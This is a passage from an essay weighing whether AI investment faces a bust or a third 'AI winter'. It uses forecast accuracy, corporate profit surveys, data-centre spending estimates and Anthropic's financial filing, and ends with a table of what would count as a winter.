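In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said six months, a reader should have assumed six to eighteen.

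In 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 percent a year before that. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

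The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

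Todd attributes part of his error to treating scores as if they rose by equal steps. Suppose a model scores 2 percent on a test and the score doubles every six months. It gains two points in the first six months, and a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 12 percent after two and a half years, but the score is 64 percent. A score also can't exceed 100 percent, so scores on every test eventually level off like the top of an S-curve, even if the models' abilities are still growing.

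Todd has argued publicly since early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, and these results favor his view, but he scored written forecasts and reported his own misses. A more important limit is that most of the forecasts were about tests with right answers, where progress is easiest to see. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

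Todd's evidence rules out one explanation for the trough, that the models stopped improving, but it doesn't show that companies got what they paid for. Expert systems in the 1980s often gave sensible answers and still cost more than they saved.

### Use is spreading faster than profit

Many companies seem to have the same trouble today. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Adoption is also uneven. According to Census figures in Fortune, more than 60 percent of American computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses. A Gartner survey found that only 22 percent of organisations had extended AI successfully across several business units or put it first in their plans. In the same survey, about 11 percent didn't know what their department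 had spent on AI in 2025.

The share could stay at 37 percent despite some progress. Newcomers with no profit to report yet could hold it down even as earlier users do better, and a yes-or-no question can't show a small gain growing into a large one. But if returns were spreading quickly, the share should have risen.

Gartner predicted in July 2024 that companies would abandon 30 percent of generative AI projects after a first trial by the end of 2025, and in October 2026 that they would cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. These figures sound worse than they are, because companies run trials partly to find out which projects to drop and may be satisfied if a reasonable share succeed.

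Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) expects at least half of generative AI projects to overrun their budgets through 2028, and blames poor technical design and lack of know-how. BigDATAwire blamed failures on messy data and missing rules. These explanations may be true, but they resemble the excuses that Konrad recorded for interactive television. Those excuses convinced people only while the general expectation lasted.

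Fear also keeps companies spending on AI. In November 2026 Gartner reported that miscalculating their AI strategy and losing out to competitors that use AI better had newly entered companies' top five emerging risks. A company that fears falling behind may keep paying for AI that hasn't yet earned anything, like the research director who doubted hydrogen and funded it anyway.

### Who is paying this time?

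In the 1980s the money came from corporate customers, start-up investors and a few governments, and DARPA paid for much of the American research. Senator estimated that commercial investment was about $1 billion in 1985. Gartner's figure for 2026 is 2,700 times as large, or roughly 900 times after inflation, although it covers much more, including chips and devices. In July 2026 Lovelock called the construction of computing capacity for AI "the largest infrastructure project ever attempted by humanity", in a Gartner release that put the year's total IT spending at $6.37 trillion.

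Large technology companies with other income now supply much of the money for AI. *Beyond the AI hype*, a page by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that they invest partly because AI fits businesses they already run, above all cloud computing. No single official can end the boom the way DARPA's managers could end a programme. But a few company boards decide on most of the construction, and they watch one another closely.

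The model developers depend on these companies and on outside investors. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports figures from the securities filing of Anthropic, one of the largest developers. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business because it was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

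The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can only meet these commitments if it continues to grow very fast. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, but at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

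These commitments resemble the promise-requirement cycle on a much larger scale. A developer's promise to buy computing power gives a data-centre company a reason to build and borrow. The contracts may steady the boom, since a company that has signed can't withdraw after the first bad result. They also mean that one customer's failure would damage its suppliers and their lenders.

### How funding could collapse while AI improves

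In October 2026 Gartner estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced construction, the cost of borrowing and a 12 percent return. If AI providers kept spending at the current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of investment could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, meaning its owners might have to record it as worth less than they paid.

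Suppose, as a simplified example, that the owners earn $300 billion from AI in 2026. If this grows by 50 percent a year, which would be an extraordinary success for an industry, the total through 2030 is about $4 trillion. That is less than half of what they need, so investors would still lose a great deal of money. To reach the required total, their earnings would have to nearly double every year.

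Construction can also fall just because growth slows. If use of AI rises from 100 units to 200, then 280, then 340, companies need 100 new units of capacity in the first year, 80 in the second and 60 in the third. Spending on new capacity drops by 40 percent even though use rises every year and nobody thinks less of AI. Chip makers and builders would suffer a bust, and their share prices would probably fall well before it.

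The boom meets at least two of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble. Nobody knows which companies will profit, and the idea that machines will soon do most intellectual work is a simple and persuasive story. The boom would meet another condition once the public can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI.

AI performance could keep improving through a bust. Finished data centres would still run, perhaps under owners who had bought them cheaply, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Americans kept buying radios while RCA's shares lost 97 percent of their value. But a bust would slow AI research more than it slowed radio, because the leading companies' experiments need the same expensive computing as their products. The remaining equipment would also be worth less than the railways of the 1840s, since AI chips become outdated within years.

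### Why the money might stay

One argument against a bust is revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account the two companies passed $100 billion in July. No AI company of the 1980s had customers on that scale. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high, so revenue could grow fast and still fall short of optimistic expectations.

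Demand also seems to exceed supply. The Centre for Future Generations cites providers who report more demand than they can serve, and Kitson quotes Lovelock's view that higher memory prices have hardly affected demand for AI infrastructure. Companies that sell computing have an incentive to say demand is strong, but their prices and waiting lists are easier to check than promises about the future.

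Buyers can also judge the product themselves. A programmer finds out within days whether a coding assistant saves time, so confidence is less likely to collapse suddenly among buyers than among investors.

Falling prices are a weaker argument than they look. The think tank quotes an OpenAI manager who said the price of AI models had fallen by 99 percent in 18 months, a decline that took solar power almost 40 years. Lower prices make many more uses affordable, but after such a drop a company must sell a hundred times as much of the same service to earn the same revenue, unless customers move to newer and more expensive models.

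Neither side's evidence settles the question. Demand is real and growing, which makes a collapse like that of expert systems unlikely. But builders have committed money on the assumption that demand will grow at a particular speed, so a funding bust could happen even if demand keeps growing, but more slowly than they assumed. CIO Dive quoted Lovelock as saying that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year". That may be right for companies that buy software, but investors' expectations are much higher and could fall further.

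### What would count as a third winter?

Some of the events that newspapers would probably call a winter don't involve a fall in both funding for AI and interest in it.

| Event | Would it be an AI winter? |
|---|---|
| AI companies' share prices halve, but spending and use keep rising | No. Investors expect less profit, but the field has lost nothing yet |
| Data-centre construction falls while revenue from AI grows | Not by itself. Companies may have built enough for now |
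| Newspapers write much less about AI | No. They did so after 2019, shortly before the biggest boom |
| Research budgets fall for two years or more after inflation, in several countries, and fewer people enter the field | Yes |
| Budgets and recruitment fall in every field during a recession | Only if AI loses clearly more than the others |
| Governments restrict AI because they think it is too dangerous | Possibly, but because AI worked too well, so it would not fit the hype-disappointment cycle |

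The two-year threshold is a judgement, chosen so that a single bad budget does not count as a winter. By these standards AI was not in a winter at the end of 2026. Spending was rising by nearly 50% a year, and more companies were using AI than ever, although Gartner had put the technology in the trough.

If another AI winter comes, historians should be able to check whether disappointment caused it more easily than they can for the winter of the 1970s, because companies now publish forecasts, revenue and spending commitments.

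Lovelock expects companies to get AI mostly as a feature of software they already use. If that happens, companies will report fewer AI projects, and surveys may show a decline even as people use AI every day. A count of AI budgets would then miss much of the spending because it would be recorded under other names, as it would have in the 1990s.
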